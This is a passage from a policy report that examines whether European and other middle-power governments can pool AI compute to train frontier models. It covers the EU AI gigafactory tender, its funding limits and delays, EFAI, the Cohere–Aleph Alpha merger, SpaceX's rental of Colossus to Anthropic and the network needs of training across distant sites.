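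The H100-equivalent also hides differences between chips. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the limit. Running a model depends more on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. Epoch AI has a separate index for this, described by the Russian outlet iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). For AI agents working with long documents, the index estimates that one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips has eight times the capacity of an H200, a close relative of the H100, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is far smaller. The exact ratio is doubtful, because the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI checked the estimate against a real system.

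Counting older fleets in H100-equivalents still overstates their value for inference, and therefore for reinforcement learning. This applies to JUPITER, whose chips belong to the same generation as the H200.

Finally, a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. If an American cloud company rents out a data centre in Frankfurt to a Korean start-up, the chips are German by location, American by ownership and Korean by use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns them to the cloud company and doesn't track where they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster dataset, classifies machines by location and warns that this doesn't show who uses them.

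The Emirati company G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, to be operated with American companies, and OpenAI's Stargate UAE is to take one gigawatt of it. The campus makes up about a fifth of the 24 gigawatts above. In Malaysia, the Chinese company ByteDance has been using 36,000 advanced chips through a cloud partner, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. A count by location would include those chips in Malaysia's total, but a coalition that included Malaysia could not use them without breaking ByteDance's contract.

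Hosting foreign-owned data centres still gives a government some bargaining power. It can tax and inspect them, and Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a meaningful share of their compute. But hosting does not give the government compute to train models on.

### Would it be enough to train a frontier model?

Abecassis and colleagues claim that the middle powers' existing, planned and "within-reach" compute is "likely" to be enough to build frontier models over the next few years. They add that keeping up would probably take much more investment. Their cost projections allow a rough test of the first claim.

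The table converts the projected cost of the leading training run into a number of chips, using the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour and a 90-day run. Each chip therefore costs $4,320 per run.

| Year | Leading run ($ billion) | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Leading cluster ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 110,000 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.15 | 270,000 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 650,000 | 10.8 |
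| 2028 | 6.6 | 1.5 million | 20.6 |

The 79,000 known H100-equivalents in the G7 countries would have needed over four months for the 2025 run and about ten for the 2026 one. On the larger estimate of Europe's AI capacity, the 2026 run would use between a seventh and a fifth of it for three months, which would be politically difficult but possible. By 2028 the leading run would need roughly all the capacity Europe is expected to have at the end of 2026, although Europe will have built more by then.

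The claim therefore holds up reasonably well for one training run in 2026, provided that governments can obtain the machines and train across many sites, but much less well for a whole research programme. Final runs used between a tenth and a quarter of research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If the coalition did one leading run a year and that run took the same share of its research compute, the total would cost $5–12 billion in 2026 and $29–69 billion in 2028. At $2 an hour each, the 2028 budget would pay for between 1.7 and 3.9 million H100-equivalents running all year.

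A coalition might have fewer failed experiments than the leader, which would lower its costs. However, there are at least two reasons to think these projections are too low. Chip-hours get cheaper over time, so the same money will buy more chips in 2028 than the table shows. The projections also extrapolate past trends from two xAI models, starting from Grok 4's $480 million for the training run and the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 for the cluster. Abecassis and colleagues repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method has significant limitations.

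Colossus 2 suggests that the cluster projection may be too low. Epoch AI estimated a hardware cost of about $13 billion for 300,000 B200 chips at a planned site in Atlanta. At that price, the 550,000 similar chips planned for Colossus 2 would cost about $24 billion. In September 2026 Colossus 2 was running at about 60% of its planned power, which suggests around $14 billion of hardware. Abecassis and colleagues projected a cost of $5.7 billion for the leading cluster in 2026 and didn't expect its cost to pass $14 billion until 2028.

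The planned compute in the claim is also behind schedule. Five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each were expected by 2027, but the Commission only opened the tender in July 2026.

### What a 15% share would take

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* calls for tripling the continent's share of world compute capacity to 15% by 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...*, describes this as building three times what exists today while the global total keeps growing. Because of that growth, Europe would have to far more than triple its own capacity to reach 15%.

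Europe 2031 forecasts that world capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with growth slowing to 25% in the last year. That implies roughly 300 gigawatts in 2030, so a 15% share would be about 45. To reach that, Europe would need to expand its expected end-of-2026 capacity more than 20-fold in four years. Europe 2031 forecasts that without a change of policy, Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to just over 5% in 2031, even if most of the announced projects go ahead.

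Leicht's budget puts chips and data centres at $50–55 billion per gigawatt, so the additional 43 gigawatts would cost about $2.2–2.4 trillion. The €100 billion of public money and €1.5 trillion of private investment proposed in the strategy come to about $1.9 trillion, which is roughly the right amount. Whether private investors would provide the €1.5 trillion is much less certain.

Money might not be enough, because the supply chain for AI chips is already near capacity. Europe 2031 therefore assumes that a larger European share would leave the world total unchanged and come mostly from the American share, which would fall by about nine percentage points. It describes two ways to achieve this. Europe could use its position in the supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, to obtain chips for its own data centres. It could also make itself a more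 attractive place for American AI companies to build. The American companies' data centres would also count towards the 15%, but their chips would belong to the companies that the coalition was meant to balance.

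## How do Europe's AI gigafactories pool compute, and how far have they got?

The AI gigafactories are the largest attempt so far by a group of states to obtain AI compute together. The European Commission hopes that up to seven sites will attract about €30 billion of public and private money. At the end of November 2026, EuroHPC, which runs the tender, was still accepting bids and had not selected any sites.

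### Public customers, private owners

The states in this scheme buy computing time rather than machines. According to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium of companies, investors and public bodies finances, builds and runs each site, at a cost of at least €4–5 billion. EuroHPC and the national governments sign a contract for a guaranteed share of the site's time. They pay in instalments over five years, starting only once the site is ready, which must be within 18 months of signature.

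The consortium therefore has to raise the money itself, but it can show lenders that a public customer has already promised to pay. EuroHPC JU expects this promise to attract more than €20 billion of private investment (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

Open Future's opinion piece *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the amended EuroHPC regulation allows the EU either to contribute directly to the cost of the computers or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU planned in its pre-call guidance to let each bidder choose, but the final tender offers only the purchase promise. Consortia therefore have to borrow more, and the public pays nothing if a site never opens.

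Eighteen member states have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. They include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria. Each state pledges money for a site on its own territory. If EuroHPC selects no site there, the pledge lapses, but the state may still buy computing time at a site elsewhere.

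A government can also be a part-owner. Infobae reports that in the Spanish consortium, the bank Santander, the builder ACS and the telecoms company Telefónica would together hold 47% and the AI company Multiverse Computing 4%, giving the private companies control. The Spanish government would own almost 48% and the Catalan government 1%. The Spanish government has authorized €719 million for its stake and another €300 million for services through EuroHPC, so it would be both an owner and a customer of the data centre.

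### Seven sites in two sizes

EuroHPC has split the tender into two lots, one for medium sites and one for large sites, and each site would grow in two phases. It sets the required size relative to JUPITER, which it treats as Europe's most powerful AI factory.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents (1 JUPITER) | 40,000 (1.7 JUPITERs) |
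| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 (3.1 JUPITERs) | 100,000 (4.2 JUPITERs) |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | up to €400 million more | up to €800 million more |
| EU money for the whole lot | up to €2 billion | up to €3 billion |

The Commission originally planned fewer, bigger sites. In February 2025 von der Leyen proposed four or five with 100,000 chips each, or 400,000–500,000 in total, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. If all seven sites in the new plan reach full size, they will have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, so on paper the plan has grown. But the first phase requires only 220,000, and the second phase isn't funded yet.

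If a B200 again counts as three H100s, a consortium could meet the 100,000 requirement with about 33,000 B200s. Even a large gigafactory at full size would then have only a third of what von der Leyen announced, if she meant 100,000 of the newest chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, describes each site as having at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips, but that isn't true of the medium sites in either phase or the large ones in the first.

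These are minimums, and EuroHPC scores bids higher if they use the latest hardware. A consortium may build as large as it likes, but it gets no extra public money for building larger.

Stan also relays the claim that the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. This is more plausible if it refers only to public machines. It can't refer to all AI data centres in Europe, because the gigafactories' 600,000 H100-equivalents would add between a third and just under a half to the total expected at the end of 2026.

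In the second phase, EuroHPC requires at least 120 megawatts of computing load at each medium site and 150 at each large one, or 930 megawatts in all. That total is slightly less than SpaceX's Colossus 2 already had in September 2026.

### How the €10 billion adds up

EU funding of €500 million for each of four medium projects and €1 billion for each of three large ones comes to €5 billion. The participating states must contribute at least as much, bringing the total to €10 billion or more.

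Only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is certain. The first phase uses that €1 billion, which comes from the current EU budget, and the states match it with another €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which the member states are still negotiating.

The €10 billion is also a ceiling that the projects may never reach. The EU can pay at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and matching national money raises the limit to 34%. A large project would have to buy €5.9 billion of equipment to get its full €1 billion from the EU, and a medium one €2.9 billion to get its €500 million. Together, the seven projects would have to spend €29.4 billion on equipment, almost all of the €30 billion that the Commission expects everyone to invest, before paying for buildings or grid connections.

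Computing equipment made up about three-quarters of the construction cost in the CFG plan for a joint laboratory. If the gigafactories are similar, a €30 billion programme would include about €22 billion of equipment and qualify for only about €7.5 billion of public money. Public funding would reach €10 billion only if private investors put in far more than the Commission has forecast.

Some applicants object that the 34% applies only to the AI chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews by an outlet called Reporter. EuroHPC's earlier guidance defines the equipment more broadly, to include storage, networking, cooling and software. But the applicants are right that buildings, staff and electricity don't count.

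The public gets computing time in return for the 34%, so calling that money a grant is also misleading. The consortium can't sell those hours to anyone else, and it benefits mainly from knowing that part of its income is certain.

### Many users and no common project

This is joint purchase, the second of the five degrees of pooling described at the start. The members negotiate together and pay under one set of contracts. Each government then decides how to use its own share, and its jobs run alongside those of the site's commercial customers.

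EuroHPC lets a government that wants to train a large model ask for a single undivided block of chips, but the consortium only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. Nobody has the authority to reserve all seven sites for one model.

Much of the public time is for using finished services rather than building models. In the first contracts, half the public time at medium sites and 40% at large ones is for such services, which include models the site already hosts and are aimed mainly at public administrations and small companies. The rest is for researchers and developers. The hosted models can be open or commercial, so European governments could end up paying to run American models in a European data centre.

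The first phase buys less compute than the size of the programme suggests. The EU and the states would spend €2 billion over five years, or about $460 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for training runs, that pays for about 26,000 H100s running all year. This is roughly equal to one more JUPITER spread over seven sites, or about an eighth of the sites' minimum capacity. The amount of compute could be lower because the governments are buying managed services rather than bare chips, or higher if they get a large bulk discount.

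Even if the members agreed to put all of this time into one model, the 26,000 chips would need about two and a half years to complete the leading training run of 2026.

### From the announcement to the latest deadline

After von der Leyen's announcement, the Commission invited informal expressions of interest, which did not commit anyone to invest. Techzine reported 76 of them, for 60 sites in 16 countries, while ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reported 77.

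The Commission first aimed to open the actual tender at the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). But EuroHPC's mandate didn't cover gigafactories until the Council of the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150 on 16 January 2026. EuroHPC then planned to open the tender in February or later, explaining that the governments first had to sign the joint procurement agreement and commit their money. The tender had slipped twice by May, and it opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November.

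The Insider's *Еврокомиссия открыла конкурс на строительство семи ИИ-«гигафабрик» на €10 млрд*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the delay was partly due to uncertainty about funding and led some companies to drop out. *L'Europa brucia l'IA sull'altare del green*, in the Italian daily La Verità, reports that the Commission had once proposed €4.1 billion of EU money for the first phase, four times the final figure, and that the interest of Germany's Schwarz group, a likely bidder, had cooled.

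Three extensions followed within five weeks:

- On 22 October the news agency Europa Press, in a report carried by Infobae, cited unnamed sources who said that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the delay very regrettable. She explained that projects worth billions require several countries and companies to work together, according to ECO.
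- On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. The official reason, given in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), is that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. For technical reasons, bidders in both lots also had to resubmit anything already in the system.
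- On 25 November it moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December 2026. El Derecho reports that this was to give bidders more time to prepare.

The lack of bids in October is weak evidence of trouble, because consortia have little reason to submit a multi-billion-euro bid three weeks early. The later extensions are stronger evidence, since governments didn't have their funding ready for the medium sites and bidders hadn't finished their plans for the large ones.

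The timetable was partly responsible for the budget problem. EuroHPC's early guidance required states to commit before the call opened, but a state that had not finished its 2026 budget could commit provisionally and confirm the money six weeks before bidding closed. If EuroHPC kept that rule, it could open the call in July without all the money, and any remaining shortfall would lead to a missed deadline in the autumn.

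EuroHPC still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, which leaves little time to evaluate medium-sized bids that arrive in February. A consortium that signs in mid-2027 would have until the end of 2028 to open its first phase.

Some bidders are ready to build even if they lose. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company, is already building a data centre near Prague and will open it regardless, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. This makes success more likely, but it also means public money may add little compute there beyond what the company would have built anyway.

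### Too small and too scattered?

La Verità points out that the Japanese investor SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion of investment in France alone, more than twice the value of the whole gigafactory programme. That is a fair comparison of ambition, but SoftBank's announcement doesn't mean its data centres are finished either.

Dividing the chips among seven projects makes it even harder to train a frontier model. A large gigafactory at full size, with no other users, would need eight months to complete the leading training run of 2026, while a single site with all 600,000 H100-equivalents would need about six weeks.

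Some projects would divide the chips further. Nokia, Telia and three other companies plan a bid called AI Gigafactory Northern with sites in Finland, Latvia, Estonia and Sweden, according to Lasi.lv's *Valmiera varētu kļūt par vienu no Ziemeļeiropas mākslīgā intelekta infrastruktūras centriem*. The Latvian site would be smaller than a full gigafactory, which EuroHPC allows if at least one site in the project reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents.

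Spreading the sites across countries has a political purpose. Each state pledges money for its own territory, so seven sites in seven countries draw on more national budgets than a single giant site, which would attract matching money mainly from its host. Several states may share the matching payment for one site, but a finance minister will find it easier to defend a data centre at home. Most of the intended users, such as universities and small companies, also don't need 100,000 chips at once.

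The Commission mainly answers complaints about the gigafactories' size by stressing sovereignty. "This is not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to Techzine. He argued that European industry needs places where European law fully protects its data from foreign interference. A site of 75,000 H100-equivalents is plenty for a hospital or a carmaker with sensitive data. But with this answer the Commission concedes that the sites are too small to satisfy people who want to match the leading American developers.

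### Who would rent the rest?

The consortia must find buyers for any compute the public sector doesn't buy. The applicants quoted by Fakti.bg doubt they can, because few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. Mistral, the most prominent European developer, isn't waiting for the gigafactories. It announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden in February 2026 and has raised money for another site near Paris, according to Techzine.

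The applicants also complain that EuroHPC requires an even split between training models and running them, when demand is about 30% training and 70% use. The rule is less restrictive than they imply, because it covers only the computing time that the public sector buys at medium sites in the first contract. The split is between development platforms and finished services, and developers can also run models on the platforms. A consortium can sell the rest of its capacity for whatever its customers want.

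The Commission expects demand to appear once the compute exists. Virkkunen calls access to computing at this scale a strategic necessity, and the Commission hopes that large, predictable orders will also encourage European companies to design AI chips, according to ITPro. Open Future argues that building ahead of demand pushes European AI towards work that needs very large data centres, whether or not European companies and researchers would have chosen it.

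### Foreign cloud companies as customers

The obvious customers for a half-empty gigafactory are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already lease much of Europe's new data centre capacity. EuroHPC names large cloud companies as possible anchor customers and exempts the services they sell from the programme's general sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the companies most able to make a gigafactory profitable are probably those whose dominance the programme should reduce.

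EuroHPC has put some limits on the risk. A European-controlled company must coordinate each project, and the staff who run its core systems must work in the EU. Every user must pass screening, including customers of an American cloud company that rents part of the site. A public oversight body must approve any major change of ownership and any access agreement that raises security concerns. Bidders who start with a few large customers must also show how they will add more European customers over time.

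These rules protect the building and the data better than they protect the purpose of the programme. If cloud companies rent most of a site, the public keeps its guaranteed hours, but the rest of the chips add to the compute of the firms a coalition would want to balance. Because the consortium has loans to repay, it has good reason to prefer cloud companies to small European customers who may not renew.

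The gigafactories' hardware would be foreign. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American, to secure chips for the winning consortia. Eighteen members of the European Parliament have warned the Commission against depending on a single supplier, meaning Nvidia. EuroHPC expects a European software stack to be running within four years of a site's opening, but it encourages rather than requires bidders to introduce European chips in the second phase.

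## What else have states and firms pooled, and what did it produce?

While the gigafactories await bids, states already share a network of smaller machines. Some have planned a joint laboratory or bought into the same AI company. None of these efforts has yet produced a model that competes with those of the leading developers. SpaceX, which trails the leaders but has far more chips than any of these projects, has rented many of its chips to Anthropic, one of the leaders.

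### Shared supercomputers

EuroHPC's network includes 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 AI factories, according to BetaKit. An AI factory is a supercomputer site that also offers support and services to start-ups and researchers.

EuroHPC chose the first seven AI factories in December 2024. Evertiq's *EU makes a push to boost European AI innovation* puts the investment at €1.5 billion, half from EU programmes and the rest from national budgets. That is about €210 million per site, roughly a twentieth of the cost of a gigafactory. Five sites would get new supercomputers, Spain would upgrade an existing one, and Greece would use one already under construction.

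Fifteen EU states took part, along with Norway and Türkiye, EuroHPC members outside the EU. But foreign partners joined only three of the seven sites. Five countries joined Finland's site, three joined Spain's and two joined Italy's. Germany, Sweden, Luxembourg and Greece each applied without a foreign partner, so much of the network consists of national machines that the EU helps to pay for.

Canada joined at the end of October 2026, at a summit with the EU in Montréal. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said this meant "access to a compute power no one can build alone". Canada plans a public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme, but had not yet chosen a builder. Solomon told BetaKit that he was open to connecting the machine to the European network later. Until then, Canada's entry adds users to the pool but no large new machine.

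### Models from public machines

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to train a complete language model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer. They used 4,096 Nvidia chips of the same type as JUPITER's. In September 2025 they released the model in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters and published their methods. Apertus was competitive with other models whose developers disclose this much, but well behind the best commercial models of its day.

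Apertus is only weak evidence that a coalition would work, because it came from one country. A national computing centre gave one team a large block of chips, and nobody had to negotiate with a foreign government about what to train.

Running the finished model has been more international. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service, offers Apertus to the public on clusters donated by national and commercial partners. This kind of pooling is technically easy because each user's request is a separate job. The service can send it to any cluster with room, and the clusters don't need to exchange data as they would in a shared training run.

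OpenEuroLLM is closer to a joint European model. Twenty universities, research institutes, companies and computing centres started the project in February 2025 to build open models for European languages, using EuroHPC machines. Its three-year budget of €37.4 million would pay for two or three senior researchers at the salaries in Leicht's moonshot plan. It can still produce useful models for languages that commercial developers neglect, but nobody could expect it to match the leading developers on that budget.

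The Trillion Parameter Consortium, formed in 2023, is looser still. Its national laboratories, universities and companies work together on methods for training very large scientific models, but keep their own machines and budgets. Its members include American government laboratories, so it was not meant to balance the United States.

### A laboratory for seven states

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) would require its members to give up more control than any of these, because its laboratory would have its own managers and researchers. The founding states are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg. The French president's office values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews.

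AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz, have promised about €800 million over five years, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The total includes money, computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not disclosed how much the laboratory will receive in cash.

The states are still considering a contribution of 100 million chip-hours a year for five years. At $2 an hour, those 500 million hours would be worth about $1 billion, or €870 million. Adding the private €800 million gives almost €1.7 billion, well above the official figure. That figure may leave out most of the public hours, value them at less than $2 each, or cover a shorter period. Leaving them out would be reasonable, since the governments haven't committed them yet.

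The hours would come from public machines rather than a new data centre for the laboratory. A hundred million hours is nearly half of what JUPITER could supply in a year running nonstop, so other users may have to give up time. The founders have not said which sites will provide the hours or how the states will divide them. The choice of sites matters because 11,400 chips at one site could train a much larger model than the same number spread over ten centres that each run their own jobs.

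The public consortium that will own the laboratory would be a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body for cross-border projects. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help select the director, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources. Because the laboratory chooses the projects, ministries would have less influence over them than if each state allocated its own computing hours.

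EFAI has not settled who may use its results. The founders want open science but also want the research to lead to new companies, and they haven't chosen licences for the models. Joint projects modelled on CERN and on Airbus handle access to results in opposite ways, and the seven states launched EFAI without choosing between the two approaches.

The organizers plan to start operations and announce more contributors in the second quarter of 2027. The research teams need a director, both legal entities and a firm reservation of computing time before they can begin.

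### Cohere, Aleph Alpha and two governments

Canada and Germany have also backed a merger of two AI companies. In April 2026 the Toronto developer Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that Germans once saw as their answer to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that the combined company is valued at about $20 billion and that Aleph Alpha's owners would get one Cohere share for every nine of theirs. The merger was still in its final stages in November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

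This merger is the deepest form of pooling, but it does not combine two efforts to build frontier models. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build them in September 2024, when its founder argued that a purely European large language model was no longer a viable business. The company turned to software that lets customers use other companies' models. Its contracts with the German digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg are among its main attractions for Cohere.

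Cohere will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Heidelberg will become a research centre, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*. The company will sell "sovereign" AI systems, which governments and regulated industries can run under their own control. The German government plans to be an anchor customer.

On 29 October 2026, Canada also announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, as part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that the government will pay in stages, tied partly to jobs and revenue. If the government pays the full amount at the planned valuation of C$35.7 billion, it will own about 4.5% of the company. In return, Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports, Cohere has promised to create jobs in Canada, keep its headquarters there and invest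 C$1.7 billion in infrastructure.

Germany is buying influence for much less. Its government plans to pay one euro for a stake in Cohere that carries special rights, the news agency dpa-AFX reports in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*. Cohere would commit to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany, and the government is considering a larger stake. The German and Canadian conditions are compatible as long as the company grows, but they would be harder to reconcile if it had to cut staff or choose one site for its main research.

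Compute is the weak part of the arrangement. Cohere will spend the C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) by 2030 on Canadian data centres and partnerships with infrastructure companies. Its total spending on compute may be higher, because its announcement of the funding round lists the infrastructure "needed to train frontier‑level enterprise models" among the uses of the money raised (Cohere, 2026). But Cohere is also spending on products and acquisitions, and it says it aims to sell to businesses and governments rather than to match the leading general models.

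Schwarz is involved in almost all of these projects. It is leading Cohere's funding round, its Stackit cloud will host Cohere's systems, and it is a founding partner of EFAI. It also owned more than a fifth of Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding round, which Schwarz joined, was announced at more than $500 million but included research, business and licensing commitments as well as equity. EFAI's €800 million may also include commitments other than equity. Adding up the headline sums for each European project would also overstate the money available, because the same few backers may have to pay for several of them.

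### SpaceX's chips go to Anthropic

The followers' public projects are small next to the computing capacity one American company has rented to a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceX's AI subsidiary, formerly xAI, had built for its own Grok models. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to SpaceX's listing prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2, the newer site.

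Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged their compute deal several times between May and October. According to its prospectus, Anthropic will pay SpaceX at most $120.5 billion until 2029, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The first periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could therefore end in late April and late June at the earliest. Most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft cannot be cancelled.

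A coalition could try to outbid Anthropic when those dates arrive. But the EU and its member states will pay €2 billion over five years in the first phase of the gigafactories, enough for about three weeks at $3.1 billion a month.

SpaceX has strong reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer. Its finance chief said in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. The two companies made the deal despite their rivalry, and although Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February.

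However, not all the rented compute was spare. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for Grok. The site's connections to two other campuses more than ten miles away were too slow, its network equipment was ageing, and it mixed several generations of chips. Mixing chips can slow training because the faster ones often have to wait for the slower ones to finish each step.

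Anthropic can work around this by using the site mainly to serve its users. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that the extra capacity was used to raise usage limits for paying customers. A coalition with few customers would have had less use for that capacity.

But technical problems at Colossus 1 cannot explain why SpaceX also rents out part of Colossus 2, which has uniform, newer chips. It rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks SpaceX probably made the deals because it wanted to raise revenue before its stock market listing, there is a real shortage of compute, and it is good at building data centres. All of these reasons would lead a follower to rent to whoever pays most, and a leading developer with billions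 in revenue can usually pay more than a public laboratory.

### Few followers pool with each other

There are few examples of follower firms sharing compute with each other. The closest is a plan by Mistral and ASML, announced at the Paris summit where the seven states launched EFAI. According to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, the two companies will develop data centres and other infrastructure in Europe for training and running advanced models. ASML makes chip-manufacturing machines, so it is an industrial partner to Mistral rather than a rival.

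Eight large European companies, including Airbus, BMW and Siemens, signed a joint pledge at the same summit. Some of them will design AI chips together for cars, aircraft and robots. This may strengthen European industry, but it does not put the companies' computing power under unified control.

Cohere's other purchases in 2026 brought it people and products rather than large amounts of compute. One was Aisle, a cybersecurity company with 50 staff. Buying small firms is an easier way to combine followers than persuading two large ones to share a cluster, because the buyer then makes the decisions.

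### From shared access to one model

The leading training run of 2026 would take about 575 million hours on H100 chips, if it costs what Abecassis and colleagues project and each chip costs $2 an hour. The table shows how long some of these arrangements would need to supply that much, if they did nothing else and all the chips could work together. It assumes that EFAI's chips are equal to H100s and that Cohere spends the whole C$1.7 billion on chips and data centres at the prices in Leicht's budget.

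| Source of compute | H100-equivalents running all year | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's proposed public hours | 11,400 | 5.8 years |
| All of JUPITER | 24,000 | 2.7 years |
| Cohere's planned Canadian infrastructure | about 38,000 | 1.7 years |
| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | under 3 months |

The five years of computing time under discussion for EFAI would therefore not be enough for one leading training run of 2026. EFAI does not plan to attempt one, and its researchers can test new methods with far fewer chips. But if a method worked, they would need much more compute to scale it up, and the founders have not said where they would get it.

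The member states could concentrate more of the compute they already share. EuroHPC has enough machines to train a much larger model than Apertus, but each machine has its own users and allocation rules. To train one competitive model, the members would have to reserve several machines for the same team for months and turn away their own researchers in the meantime. The Swiss could do this at a smaller scale because the computing centre was also a partner in the model. EFAI's founders would have to do it across seven countries, starting by deciding which country gives up its machines first.

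## Can machines in many places and under many owners train one model?

If seven governments reserved their best machines for one team, the machines would still be hundreds of kilometres apart, connected by links far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Several groups have trained a single model under such conditions. But each extra site wastes some of the compute, and a small site can waste more than it adds.

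### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

In pre-training, a developer feeds text to the model in large batches, each split among many groups of chips that hold their own copies of the model. From its share, each group computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to adjust that parameter to improve the model's predictions. The groups must exchange and average their gradients and all make the same adjustment before they can start the next batch, so one slow chip or cable delays every group.

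*Agora* (2026) explains that this method relies on a very fast network, chips of a single type, and one operator who owns all the hardware and rarely loses any of it. Even a single owner has trouble keeping all its hardware running. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

Inside one data centre, exchanging data between chips slows training very little. Nvidia tripled the number of chips training a two-trillion-parameter model, from 4,096 to 12,288, and got 98.2% of the ideal speed-up, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026).

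Exchanging gradients is much slower between data centres. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each number in its gradient takes up two bytes. Every exchange then moves 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the chips need about five seconds to process a batch, they would sit idle 97% of the time.

### Laying better cables

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 American sites. A 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre would connect them at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The sites could exchange gradients for a model of 72 trillion parameters in under a quarter of a second, and the run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410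 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The trillion-parameter model would need much less capacity, about 70 terabits per second between sites to keep each exchange under a quarter of a second. That is roughly a third of MAREA's capacity. The price would not fall in proportion, because most of the money goes to digging trenches. But even $410 million is only a little over 1% of the €30 billion that the European Commission hopes the gigafactories will attract.

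A coalition could afford the cables, but getting permission to lay them would be harder. Epoch AI expects that getting permits in several states would be complicated for a single American company, and a European ring would need permits from several countries.

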